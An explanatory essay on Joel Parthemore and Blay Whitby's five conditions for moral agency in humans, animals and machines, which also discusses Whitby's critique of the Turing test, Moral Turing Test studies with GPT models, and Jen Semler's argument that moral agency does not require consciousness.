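# Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby on what makes an artificial agent a moral agent

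## Who are Parthemore and Whitby, and what question did they ask?

Joel Parthemore is a cognitive scientist who works on the theory of concepts. Blay Whitby is a philosopher of computing at the University of Sussex who has published on the ethics of artificial intelligence since the 1980s. In three papers published from 2012 to 2014, they asked what an agent needs before anyone can rightly hold it responsible for its actions. They set out five conditions that apply equally to humans, animals and machines, and concluded that no machine they knew of met them. They also held that people should treat some machines, up to a point, as if they were moral agents, and should never let other machines take the blame for human decisions.

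### Agents, patients and standing

In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2012) use "moral agent" to mean an agent that it is appropriate to hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. The ordinary example is an adult human. If she backs her car into a neighbour's fence, the neighbour can ask her why, blame her if she was careless, and expect her to pay for the repair.

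A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it can be held responsible. For example, nobody today prosecutes a dog for biting, but someone who beats a dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner. "Moral standing" means counting morally as an agent, a patient or both. An adult human has standing as both, and a dog only as a patient. On nearly everyone's view, a laptop has no moral standing, so someone who smashes it wrongs only its owner.

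"Appropriately" is the important word in the definition. People often blame machines, and Parthemore and Whitby give the example of someone who complains that a laptop "ate my file". They ask when such blame is warranted, whereas psychologists study when people feel it. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of that psychological research, uses "moral agents" for entities that can do right and wrong, and covers how far people see AI systems that way. A survey showing that most people regard a chatbot as a moral agent would not answer Parthemore and Whitby's question.

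All five of Parthemore and Whitby's conditions concern agency. A machine that fails them is not a fit target for blame, but it might still be possible to wrong it. A dog can be wronged, for example, though few people would credit it with the explicit idea of right and wrong that one of the conditions requires. Whether a machine can be wronged, and so is a moral patient, needs a separate argument. The philosopher John Basl (2012) offered one in the same conference volume, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He concluded that machines are not moral patients until someone builds one with a certain kind of consciousness. Parthemore and Whitby require consciousness too, but they also require a concept of morality. A conscious machine without that concept might be a patient on Basl's view, but it would not meet their conditions for agency.

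### Joel Parthemore

Parthemore studied at Sussex as an undergraduate in the early 1980s and returned for a doctorate in its informatics department. In the doctoral thesis, *Concepts enacted* (2011), Parthemore complained that cognitive scientists rely on a theory of concepts without stating or defending it. Parthemore traced most of the disputes about concepts to the question of whether a concept is a representation in the mind or an ability, such as the ability to tell dogs from cats, and argued that both views are necessary. Parthemore then extended the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's geometric theory of concepts and tried out the extension in a simple computer program.

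Parthemore's theory of concepts matters to ethics because responsibility depends on concepts. To blame someone for lying, rather than for saying something false, we have to suppose that she has some grasp of what a lie is. Explaining what it takes to be responsible therefore includes explaining what it takes to have a concept, and Parthemore and Whitby use the theory this way in their joint papers.

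By 2012 Parthemore was at the Centre for Cognitive Semiotics at Lund University in Sweden, which studies how minds make and use meaning. Lund University lists several publications on concepts from those years, along with an anthology on the history and philosophy of astrobiology that Parthemore edited with three colleagues. Astrobiology is related to the subject of the joint papers, since anyone who wonders about minds on other planets must also decide what to look for in a being of unfamiliar origin. Parthemore later became a guest researcher at the University of Skövde, also in Sweden, which lists work up to 2023.

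Parthemore's main later piece on machine minds is *Intelligence, super-intelligence, superintelligence++, and ChatGPT* (2023), written a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Parthemore judged the chatbot to be more like Eliza than different from it. Eliza was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which kept up a conversation by matching patterns in what people typed. The evidence was a handful of exchanges, some stronger than others. In one, Parthemore mentioned being American, declared that all Americans are liars, and asked whether the statement was true or false. ChatGPT called it false, as a hasty generalization. Parthemore counted this as a failure to spot a paradox, but the statement can be false without paradox if some American sometimes tells the truth. ChatGPT did worse on a riddle about two people's ages, answering 21 and 31.5 instead of 28 and 21, and it repeated the mistake after Parthemore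 pointed it out.

Failures like these are evidence about the models of early 2023, but not much about later ones. In the other half of the paper, which does not depend on them, Parthemore questions three assumptions behind talk of superintelligent machines: that researchers know what intelligence is and can measure it on one scale, that intelligence can exist apart from life, and that people already know in principle how to build a human-level mind. The second doubt carries over from the joint papers, which require a moral agent to be alive. Parthemore does not rule out machine intelligence, and proposes that the human mind can probably be described by a formal system far more expressive than those that run present computers, and that people could build such a system.

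### Blay Whitby

Whitby came to the joint papers from the practical side. The University of Sussex's list of Whitby's publications includes three books: *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988), *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence: The Legal, Moral and Ethical Dimensions* (1996) and *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2008). As the first two titles show, Whitby was treating AI as a profession, with standards of conduct and a place in the law, decades before most of the public had used it. The list also includes papers on the abuse of robots, on robot lovers and on robot nannies.

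In a 1996 chapter, Whitby called the Turing test AI's "biggest blind alley". The mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to identify which one is a machine. Many people took the game as a definition of intelligence, but Whitby thought Turing meant it to show how much human attitudes matter when we call something intelligent.

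Whitby then borrowed Turing's method. Turing had replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a question about the game. *Computing Machinery and Morality*, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople's profile of Whitby, does the same for morals. Programmers had already tried to bring decision-support systems into work that involves moral judgement, such as advising on patient care, deciding who is entitled to social benefits, and giving ethical advice to medical staff. Whitby proposed replacing the many questions these systems raise with a clearer one: under what circumstances, if any, would people accept a moral judgement from a machine? Whitby argued that there are such circumstances, and that the practical problems are therefore urgent. But Whitby also warned against concluding that computers should make such decisions because they already do, and thought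 their apparent freedom from prejudice a myth, since in practice they carry their designers' prejudices.

Whitby's *On Computable Morality* (2011) returns to the idea of machines as moral advisers and separates the question of whether machines can do this from whether they should. The two questions partly overlap. For example, a conventional system that follows written rules may be more predictable than other kinds of AI, so the choice of technique can itself be a moral choice. Whitby also asks whether somebody should control or ban research in this area.

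None of this required a view on whether the machine was a moral agent. People can follow advice from something that could never be to blame for it, which is much of why the situation is worrying. If a benefits office turns a family away on a program's recommendation, and the program cannot be responsible, then some person must be. To say that firmly, one needs an account of what responsibility requires and a reason to think the program does not meet those requirements. Parthemore and Whitby give such an account in their joint papers.

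### The three papers

The first joint paper Parthemore and Whitby published was the second they wrote. It opened the proceedings of *The Machine Question*, a symposium held in Birmingham in July 2012 as part of a congress in honour of Turing. The organisers, David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance, asked contributors whether a machine could be a legitimate moral agent or moral patient, and what moral claim it might have. Gunkel and Bryson had been on opposite sides of that argument for years.

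Parthemore and Whitby present their 2012 symposium paper as a sequel to an article then forthcoming in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. That article was published in 2013 as *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?*, although Lund's record keeps an earlier title, *When is any agent a moral agent?* It sets out the conditions for moral agency and suggests how to decide whether an agent meets them. The 2012 paper summarises this work, disputes some claims that existing programs are conscious, and then discusses robot dogs and military drones. It was later published as a journal article, *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2014), with an almost identical abstract.

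Parthemore and Whitby went on to edit a volume on mental illness together in 2013. In 2023 they contributed the paper *Artefactual ethics as opportunity to rethink "natural" ethics* to the same convention as Parthemore's paper on ChatGPT.

### Why they think the question about machines misleads

That last title reflects an attitude found in all their joint work. In the 2013 article, Parthemore and Whitby write that asking whether an artifact could be a moral agent is a useful way into discussion "but ultimately misleading". In the 2012 and 2014 papers, they call the question a red herring. They want to know what *any* agent needs to be a moral agent.

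In their 2012 paper, Parthemore and Whitby say that a moral agent need not have evolved naturally or have the usual biological make-up. They call an artificial moral agent conceivable and, on the face of it, possible in theory. A sceptic therefore cannot rule out a robot just because somebody built it. The sceptic has to name something the robot lacks, and a human being who lacked it would also fail to be a moral agent. The argument is then about what any moral agent needs.

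Parthemore and Whitby probably start with machines because humans are too familiar. We assume that the adults around us understand what they are doing and know that they are the ones doing it, so we seldom notice that blame relies on that assumption. A machine that gets some of the outward behaviour right without any of the understanding makes the assumption visible.

In *Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise*, an undated seminar abstract, Parthemore goes further and makes the red herring a starting point instead of a conclusion. This is somewhat awkward because about half of the 2012 paper is about machines, and its advice about robot dogs and drones is specific to artifacts. The two positions are compatible if we separate theory from practice. A theory of moral agency doesn't need to treat machines separately, but people who own robots or send them into battle still have to decide how to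 treat them and whom to blame when something goes wrong.

### Reasons and means as well as results

Other writers used "moral agent" more loosely. Parthemore and Whitby single out Wendell Wallach, who has written with Colin Allen on how to teach robots right from wrong. They read him as counting an agent as moral if it does the appropriate things, meaning that it produces the right consequences. They object that a moral agent must also do those things for the appropriate reasons and by the appropriate means.

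A hospital's dispensing machine blocks a fatal dose because its software rejects any number above a limit. A nurse refuses to give the same dose because it would kill the patient. The result is the same, but only the nurse has a reason that anyone could praise. The means matter too. A nurse who forges a doctor's signature to get a patient an urgently needed drug has aimed at a good result, but still has to answer for the forgery. Parthemore and Whitby define moral agency by responsibility, and we judge responsibility by asking what someone did, why and how, so they could hardly have considered results alone. They think the same three elements are involved in doing the morally right thing generally. They know that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, will disagree, and they leave that argument for another occasion.

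When Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to act for the appropriate reasons, they must mean that it is *able* to act for moral reasons, whether or not it does so in a given case. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude a nurse who withholds the fatal dose only to sell the drug, and we want to hold people like her responsible.

Parthemore and Whitby's disagreement with Wallach is partly about what "moral agent" means. They allow that a test of outward moral performance, like the one Allen and colleagues proposed, may have merits if agency is judged mainly by results. An engineer who only wants a hospital robot to stop harming patients can safely use the term in this loose sense. The problem arises when someone switches to the other sense and concludes from the robot's good record that the robot, rather than the hospital, is to blame for the first death.

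## What must an agent be able to do to count as a moral agent?

Parthemore and Whitby arrange their conditions as a ladder, on which each rung is supposed to need the ones below it. A moral agent must:

1. be embedded in a physical and social world, with a body suited to acting in it;
2. be alive, in some sense that does not require ordinary biology;
3. have a sophisticated command of concepts, including a concept of morality;
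4. be aware of itself as the one who thinks and acts;
5. be able to use signs to communicate with others.

Parthemore and Whitby adapted the ladder from the "semiotic hierarchy" of Jordan Zlatev, a researcher at Lund who studies how meaning arises. Zlatev distinguished four levels of meaning: life, consciousness, the sign function (the ability to let one thing stand for another) and language. The hierarchy bears on ethics because when we hold someone to account, we assume that her actions have moral meaning to both her and the people judging her. Parthemore and Whitby made explicit the need for a body and surroundings, which Zlatev had assumed, and divided consciousness into the use of concepts and full self-awareness. They also left out language, because an agent might show its moral agency through gestures or pictures.

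Zlatev later revised the hierarchy in *Meaning making from life to language* (2018), calling the original version rather static and one-directional. He added a fifth level for meanings that people share without signs, and described how lower levels support higher ones and higher ones reshape the lower. Parthemore and Whitby's list fits the revised version better in at least one place. Their third condition requires an explicit concept of oneself, which is the subject of the fourth, so an agent could not fully meet the third before beginning to meet the fourth.

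### A body and a shared moral world

Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent needs other moral agents. Promising, for instance, makes sense only where somebody else can rely on the promise. They think moral reasoning is social from the start, and that even private moral reasoning develops from a space of reasons that people share.

They also argue that the agent needs a suitable body, both to carry out the actions for which others hold it accountable and to give evidence of why they should. This argument shows less than it seems to, because a program that moves money between bank accounts acts on real people, and its records are evidence of what it did. Parthemore and Whitby consider an agent that exists only inside a computer simulation, and reply that a model of a moral agent should not be confused with a moral agent. That is a good reply about a simulated town with simulated victims,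 but it does not cover software whose actions have effects outside the computer. If they count the bank's network as that software's environment, the requirement of a body excludes very little.

### Concepts, and what an agent must be able to infer

Parthemore (2014), in *The case for protoconcepts*, describes concepts as the building blocks of structured thought. They are stable enough to apply in many contexts and flexible enough to adjust to each one. They can also be recombined endlessly, so someone who can think that the dog bit Ann can also think that Ann bit the dog. The thinker must also be in control of her concepts, able to form new ones and drop those she no longer needs. Parthemore believes some other species have concepts in this sense, and that language extends concepts but is not their source.

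Parthemore also complained that designers built too much into the AI programs of the time. This complaint applies much more to hand-written systems than to systems that learn from data.

A moral agent needs more than most users of concepts have. Parthemore and Whitby require an explicit concept of morality, an explicit concept of self, and at least an implicit concept of what a concept is. They expect readers to object to the third requirement, since many people could not define "concept", but they ask only that the agent be able to shift her attention from the things she thinks about to the thoughts themselves. Without that ability, she could not ask whether one of her thoughts or intentions was wrong.

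They then name three moral inferences that she must be able to make in practice, whether or not she could state them:

- From kind to kind. If *x* is a kind of *y*, she must see how "doing *x* is wrong" is connected with "doing *y* is wrong". If lying is wrong, then lying to a tax inspector is presumably wrong too.
- From victim to doer. She must be able to connect "*y* doing *x* to me is wrong" with "my doing *x* to *y* is wrong". A child who protests when her brother takes her toy has to see that the same objection applies when she takes his.
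- From cases to a principle. If *w*, *x* and *y* are all kinds of *Z*, she must be able to go from the wrongness of each to the wrongness of *Z*.

The second inference relies on the same ability as the sentences about Ann and the dog, which is to keep the action fixed while swapping who does it and who it is done to. It is probably the most important of the three for responsibility, because an agent who never made the swap could resent being robbed without seeing anything wrong with robbing others. The third is induction, which can mislead. A child scolded for shouting in church, in the library and at dinner may conclude that shouting is always wrong. Parthemore and Whitby ask that a moral agent be able to generalise, and an agent can have that ability and still sometimes generalise badly.

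### Self-awareness and signs

Parthemore and Whitby hold that every user of concepts has at least an implicit concept of self. An animal that ducks under a branch treats its own body differently from the branch without reflecting on the difference. A moral agent needs an explicit concept of herself as a being with thoughts and intentions. They argue that she must be able to hold herself responsible, and that we cannot hold someone responsible if she has no idea that she, rather than someone else, is or could be responsible.

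Suppose a driver watches security footage of a car scraping a parked van and condemns the culprit, without realising that the car is his. He knows that someone did wrong, but he will not apologise or pay until he thinks "that was me". He can still be to blame, because he can have that thought, and will once he sees the number plate. It would make no sense to blame an agent that could never have it, even if the agent registered the damage and changed its behaviour afterwards.

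The argument for signs is weaker. Parthemore and Whitby hold that an agent must be able to communicate evidence of her moral responsibility through some conventional channel, as a handshake expresses friendship. They write that a private moral world is not enough. But other people seem to be the ones who need this communication, to find out that an agent is responsible, and Parthemore and Whitby themselves separate the requirements for having moral agency from the grounds for attributing it. A murderer who is completely paralysed the next day can no longer communicate but is still responsible for the murder. They could answer that he once had the ability, and that nobody acquires a moral outlook without exchanging signs with others. That would make signs a condition of becoming a moral agent, which is more plausible than a condition of remaining one.

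### From colours to lies

Parthemore and Whitby apply these abstract requirements to a particular agent using Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces theory, which treats concepts as regions in a space where distance measures dissimilarity. In Gärdenfors's standard example, colour, three numbers fix a colour's position in the space: its hue, saturation (how vivid it is) and brightness. These dimensions are "integral", meaning that one can't be specified without the others. For example, a patch with a hue must also have some brightness.

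The theory uses prototypes, or best examples, to divide the space. If one point marks the most typical red and another the most typical orange, a new shade counts as red when it lies closer to the first point. In general, with prototypes *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a shade *s* falls under concept *i* when its distance to *pᵢ* is no greater than its distance to any other prototype. Mathematicians call the resulting pattern of cells a Voronoi tessellation.

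This theory gives colour, musical tone, trees and democracy each a separate space, but it leaves open how those spaces fit together in one mind. Parthemore and A. F. Morse proposed an answer in *Representations reclaimed* (2010), and Parthemore developed it into the unified conceptual space theory. The unified theory places all of an agent's concepts in a single "space of spaces" with three axes that every concept shares. Parthemore and Whitby illustrate these axes with the concept of a lie.

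The axis of generality orders concepts from broad to specific. LIE, for example, falls under MORAL ACTION, which falls under CONCEPT. CHEATING ON YOUR TAXES falls under LIE, and CHEATING ON YOUR 2012 INCOME TAXES is more specific still.

A lie told to cover another lie and a lie about a lie are both of a higher order than a plain lie along the axis of abstraction. Parthemore and Whitby place a MASK in the concrete direction, which presents a false face that one can touch.

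One moves along the axis of alternatives by changing the value of an integral dimension of the concept. Lies, for example, vary in how much the speaker leaves out and how much falsehood she puts in. Changing these amounts moves one between lies of omission, such as selling a car without mentioning its faulty brakes, and lies of commission, such as swearing that the brakes are new.

The theory also relates a concept to more distant concepts, namely its parts and the things that commonly accompany it but aren't essential to it.

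Parthemore wrote a mind-mapping program based on the theory. Drawing a concept and its neighbours makes the user's implicit understanding explicit, and so easier to examine and revise. Parthemore and Whitby propose using the same program to explore an agent's "moral space", the part of the larger space that holds its moral concepts.

The LIE example also shows how much a map of concepts depends on who draws it. Many people would say that a carnival mask deceives nobody, and would place it far from lying. That disagreement is no problem when people map their own concepts, since the map should bring out such differences. But when a researcher maps somebody else's concepts, the result may reflect the researcher's idea of a lie. Parthemore (2013), in *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory*, makes this problem harder by locating concepts in the interaction between an agent and its environment, and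 by calling first-person methods indispensable to any empirical study of them. A researcher can ask a person to check the map, but it is much less clear what a machine's approval of its own map would show.

### Three signs, and no pass mark

Before mapping an agent's moral space, an observer needs some reason to think the agent has one. Parthemore and Whitby name three signs, adapted from work by the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels on whether animals have concepts. The agent should be able to derive general principles from particular cases and apply principles to new cases. It should use this ability flexibly, especially in unfamiliar situations. It should also show surprise or frustration when something violates its moral expectations.

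Suppose a care robot's makers have taught it not to read patients' letters. It shows the first sign if it also declines to listen to their phone calls, and the second if it opens a letter anyway because an unconscious patient's allergy card may be inside. It shows the third if it is visibly unsettled when a trusted nurse reads a patient's diary aloud for fun. Parthemore and Whitby believe that no agent could do all this without meeting the five conditions. A machine that showed all three signs without being alive would be evidence against that belief.

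Research on language models suggests what observers would look for. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings of "moral hypocrisy", or gaps between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgements of concrete cases. These gaps bear on the first sign. On flexibility, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when small changes of wording altered the moral meaning of a scenario, people's ratings shifted far more than the models' did. Both findings concern particular models, and later models may do better.

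Parthemore and Whitby contrast their approach with the Moral Turing Test, which the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. In the basic version, a judge compares moral answers from a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Because a machine could fail by giving better answers than the human, Allen and colleagues added a comparative version, in which the judge says which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

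Parthemore and Whitby tie moral agency to responsibility, and they consider any such pass-or-fail test "grossly unethical". They argue that people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions from a simple failure, and that nobody seriously proposes a general test of this kind for humans. Their 2013 article offers the mapping tools as a way to find the "nature and extent" of an agent's moral agency, which suggests that they expect it to come in degrees.

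The objection goes back to Whitby's 1996 chapter on the original Turing test. In the web version, *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby argued that the test is defective as a definition of intelligence because it gives no idea of what partial success would look like and no guidance on how to achieve success. Whitby compared AI with flight. Engineers built working aircraft by understanding aerodynamics, and a test that required a machine to pass for a bird would have misdirected them. Whitby also denied that an intelligent machine would need to pass Turing's test, since the test largely measures whether the machine shares the judge's culture.

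Whitby reads the imitation game as a lesson about human attitudes rather than a definition, and he starts from codebreaking. Before the war, Polish codebreakers had worked out the physical structure of the Enigma machine from its output, an achievement few people besides Turing fully appreciated. In the first form of the game, a judge tries to make a similar inference about people, using typed answers to work out which hidden player is a man and which is a woman. If a machine could take a player's place and do as well, physical differences would seem less important.

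Part of the evidence for this reading is poor. Whitby wrote that Turing was always careful to speak of a "game", but a student blogger pointed out in *Misreading the Turing Test, or stumbling around in Blind Alleys* (2011) that Turing's paper repeatedly calls it a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise presents the test as Turing's own proposal. Whitby also thought machines would probably never succeed at the game, but language models have since succeeded. The two defects do not depend on either point, and both apply to a moral version of the test.

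Others have since debated the moral Turing test. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argued that engineers should instead design a system whose decisions explicitly represent the norms behind them, and then verify its behaviour. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024.

### What happened when GPT-4 took the test

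In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, a team led by the psychologist Eyal Aharoni ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). They took ten short scenarios from Aharoni's earlier research, five involving moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five involving breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and selected the best answer for each scenario. They gave GPT-4 the same questions, with a limit of 600 characters, and kept its first answer to each.

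A sample of 299 US adults then compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and the team analysed the responses of 286. On average, participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities. They thought the author was more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and a better person, and they agreed with the answers more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, and the preference for its answers was consistent but modest. The median overall score was −1.4 on a scale from −10 (the computer better every time) to +10 (the human better every time).

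GPT-4 failed the basic test. Once the team revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified the chatbot's answer more than half the time. Depending on the pair, between 58% and 82% of participants identified it correctly. About 70% mentioned word choice, and as many mentioned length, since GPT-4's answers were somewhat longer. Participants could not question either author, and the team had not asked GPT-4 to pass as human.

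The same answers therefore passed one version of the test and failed the other. Aharoni and colleagues suggest they failed partly because they were too good. Neither result settles whether GPT-4 was responsible for anything. The participants seem to have treated responsibility and consciousness as separate questions. They thought it unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious (2.3 on a scale of 1 to 5), yet leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information they share (3.5).

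Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, ran a second trial with older GPT-3.5 models, 60 scenarios and 230 judges. The judges again preferred the models' justifications in moral scenarios, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it. According to the review in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, researchers had found by 2025 that people can rate a model's moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. These studies compared written advice, and someone can write advice well without ever following it.

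### Do the five conditions work as a test anyway?

Parthemore and Whitby call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. They also call them "descriptive rather than stipulative", meaning that a researcher who presents a moral agent without a body has to explain why it should still count, but they do not rule one out by definition.

These two descriptions conflict. If a condition is necessary, then whatever lacks it is not a moral agent, and no explanation can change that. The list can then only be used to rule candidates out, never to show that one is a moral agent. Parthemore and Whitby's worry about the Moral Turing Test was also about candidates failing it.

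Parthemore and Whitby can avoid the conflict by dropping the word "necessary" and treating the conditions as strong presumptions. A doctor who finds no pulse has good reason to think the patient is dead, but will change her mind if she learns that the patient has a heart pump that moves blood in a steady stream. Similarly, a machine's lack of a body or a life would count heavily against its being a moral agent until someone explained what served the same function. This fits their remark that the conditions are a foundation from which to start looking. It also leaves room for philosophers like Jen Semler, who takes up the burden of proof in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* (2025). She offers a rival list of four capacities and argues that they do not require consciousness.

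A candidate that survives the presumptions still needs closer examination. A map of its moral space was supposed to provide this, but nobody appears to have published one for an artificial agent. Few people have used the theory behind such maps. Most of the works that the publisher lists as citing *Representations reclaimed* have Parthemore as an author.

The closest work comes from researchers who study the internals of language models by other methods. The studies reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that models represent moral judgements internally in ways that match human ideas of right and wrong. They also found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity can reveal which broad moral concern, such as harm or fairness, a text involves. This clearly parallels Gärdenfors's central idea that likeness of meaning is closeness in a space, and researchers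 can measure the distances without asking the model to draw anything. But according to the same review, these representations are brittle, and some models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A map of such a model might have to include the person it was talking to. Parthemore's theory would predict roughly this, because it places concepts between an agent and its surroundings.

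## Does a moral agent have to be alive and conscious?

Parthemore and Whitby's argument that a moral agent has to be alive starts from the premise that blame assumes the wrongdoing means something to the wrongdoer. They think blaming a machine makes no sense if nothing matters to it.

### Why life?

Parthemore and Whitby take the argument from Zlatev, who held that all living systems, and no others, are capable of meaning. It runs roughly like this:

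1. An agent is responsible only if her actions have moral meaning for her.
2. Things have meaning for a system only if they can go well or badly by the system's own standard.
3. A system has a standard of its own only if it works to preserve itself.
4. A system that preserves itself in this way is alive.

Sugar is good for a bacterium, whatever anyone thinks, because the bacterium falls apart without food. A thermostat also has a target, but the householder sets it, and the thermostat would last just as long at fifteen degrees as at twenty.

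Parthemore and Whitby define life using autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep it running and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. A cell, for example, builds the membrane that holds its chemistry together. A car factory is "allopoietic" because it makes cars rather than factories, and it relies on people to build its walls and on its owners to decide its purpose. Parthemore and Whitby add that an autopoietic system continually remakes itself and adapts, while an allopoietic one has at most the appearance of autonomy.

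This definition does not mention DNA or evolution. Maturana and Varela called living things machines, meaning that their organisation defines them, and many different materials could realise that organisation. Parthemore and Whitby value this breadth. Unlike Zlatev, they would even accept an agent with no normal history, such as Swamp Man, an imaginary double of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. An artificial moral agent therefore remains possible in principle, but its builders would have to make something that then continued to produce itself.

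The third step of the argument is the doubtful one. Parthemore and Whitby quote with approval Zlatev's demand that a system's values serve to preserve its organisation. Taken literally, this would disqualify the value a woman acts on when she risks her life by jumping into a river to save a stranger. They could reply that self-preservation gives a creature its first stake in the world, and that its other values develop from it. But then they would have to explain why a stake in the world could not begin some other way, for example with goals that engineers train into a machine. It wouldn't be enough to object that such goals come from outside, since children get most of their moral values from parents and teachers.

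Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, raised related objections to the "organic view", which Steve Torrance, one of the organisers of the 2012 symposium, had set out sympathetically. On this view, only self-maintaining beings can have feelings, and only beings with feelings can be moral agents. Tollon replied that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, though it would be a stretch to say they have experiences, and asked why experience could not arise from programming. Parthemore and Whitby can accept the point about plants, because they claim only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. They do not answer the question about programming in their 2012 paper. They connect life with meaning, and would need a further argument to connect it with experience.

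### Two sides of one coin

Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent must be conscious, and indeed self-conscious, because she needs concepts of morality and of herself. They call concepts and consciousness "two sides of one coin" because concepts require some level of consciousness and consciousness requires some conceptual structure. They reason that conscious thought, however one defines it, has the marks of conceptual thought: its parts recombine, and the thinker controls it.

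If all conscious thought is structured, then consciousness requires concepts. But the argument that moral agents must be conscious needs the converse, that having concepts requires consciousness. This does not follow, because some structured thought might occur without consciousness. Control is the most promising link from concepts to consciousness, since it is hard to picture someone deliberately revising an idea she is in no way aware of, but Parthemore and Whitby do not develop the point.

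They do apply it to the machines of their day. They write that, judging by the talk at a recent conference, most researchers in machine consciousness believed their creations had reached at least "minimal" consciousness, though the same people were more careful in print. Parthemore and Whitby object to two habits. One is reducing consciousness to something easier to build or measure. For example, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed a quantity called φ (phi), which measures how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. It was popular because researchers could use the number to rank existing machines by how conscious they are.

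The other habit is confusing a model of consciousness with consciousness itself. Parthemore and Whitby's main example is LIDA, a program based on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many processes compete and the winner's content is broadcast to all the rest. LIDA repeats a short cycle in which it interprets its situation, picks out the part that most needs attention, broadcasts that part, and chooses an action. Its developers called the broadcasting step "the consciousness phase". Two of them, Uma Ramamurthy and Stan Franklin, argued that LIDA represents deliberate actions as streams of behaviour and "thus" has a volitional self. They suggested that a robot built on LIDA, with some further parts, might be close to subjective consciousness.

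Parthemore and Whitby reply by asking whether LIDA is suitably embodied, whether it is alive or only "alive", and whether it is the right sort of concept user. They find the answers unclear, which is a milder verdict than the debunking they promise at the start of the paper. They also point out that no researchers they know of claim to have built something alive, but this is an objection only for readers who already accept that a moral agent must be alive.

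Parthemore and Whitby's warning about models is right for some things but not for others. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of an adding machine really does add, because adding is a matter of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. The dispute about LIDA therefore depends on whether a computer model of consciousness would itself be conscious, and they assume that it would not.

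### A moral agent that feels nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. She imagines a team that can give a robot every sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and argues that the team could still build a moral agent. For her, a moral agent is a genuine source of moral action, which can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that none of the four capacities she lists requires phenomenal consciousness.

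- Action. To act intentionally is to act from beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often have no feel. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to hold that belief.
- Moral concepts. An agent who has never felt pain can know that others want to avoid it, how it affects them and that causing it is bad. She lacks part of the concept, but nobody has the whole of any concept.
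- Responsiveness to reasons. An agent must notice what is morally relevant, count it as a reason and adjust her decision. If the quick way home would injure a bystander, she can register the injury, weigh it against the time saved and take the longer road without any pang.
- Moral understanding. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. All of these are abilities to reason.

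Semler then describes a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. The zombie has hurt someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason to excuse it merely because it does not know what being hurt feels like.

Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's doctorate, had argued that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler answers that our own experience is a poor guide to other people's. Having been sad does not tell someone what depression is like, and we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine its suffering. These examples show that no *particular* experience is necessary. A man born unable to feel physical pain is still to blame if he breaks somebody's arm, but he has been frightened and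 lonely, so he knows what it is for something to feel bad. Véliz's claim is about a being that has never felt anything, and Semler admits that her own argument about that case is partly speculative. Semler concludes that people who require consciousness must now explain why.

Semler lists Parthemore and Whitby among writers who presuppose consciousness "more implicitly", but their 2012 paper says openly that moral agency requires consciousness, and indeed self-consciousness. Although Semler cites the later articles, the 2014 one is a version of the 2012 paper.

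Her remark is fairer if we consider what each side means by "consciousness". Semler separates phenomenal consciousness from "access consciousness", which a mental state has when its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. She considers access consciousness clearly necessary for moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby never draw this distinction. They tie consciousness to concepts through structure and control, which a being might have without feeling anything. If they mean only access consciousness, they agree with Semler.

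But their complaint about LIDA suggests that they mean felt experience as well as access consciousness. Sending information to the rest of a system is very nearly what access consciousness is, so a program that really did this would have it, and they would have little left to object to. If they do mean both, their argument supports access consciousness while their conclusion is about felt experience, and Semler is right that they presuppose the difference.

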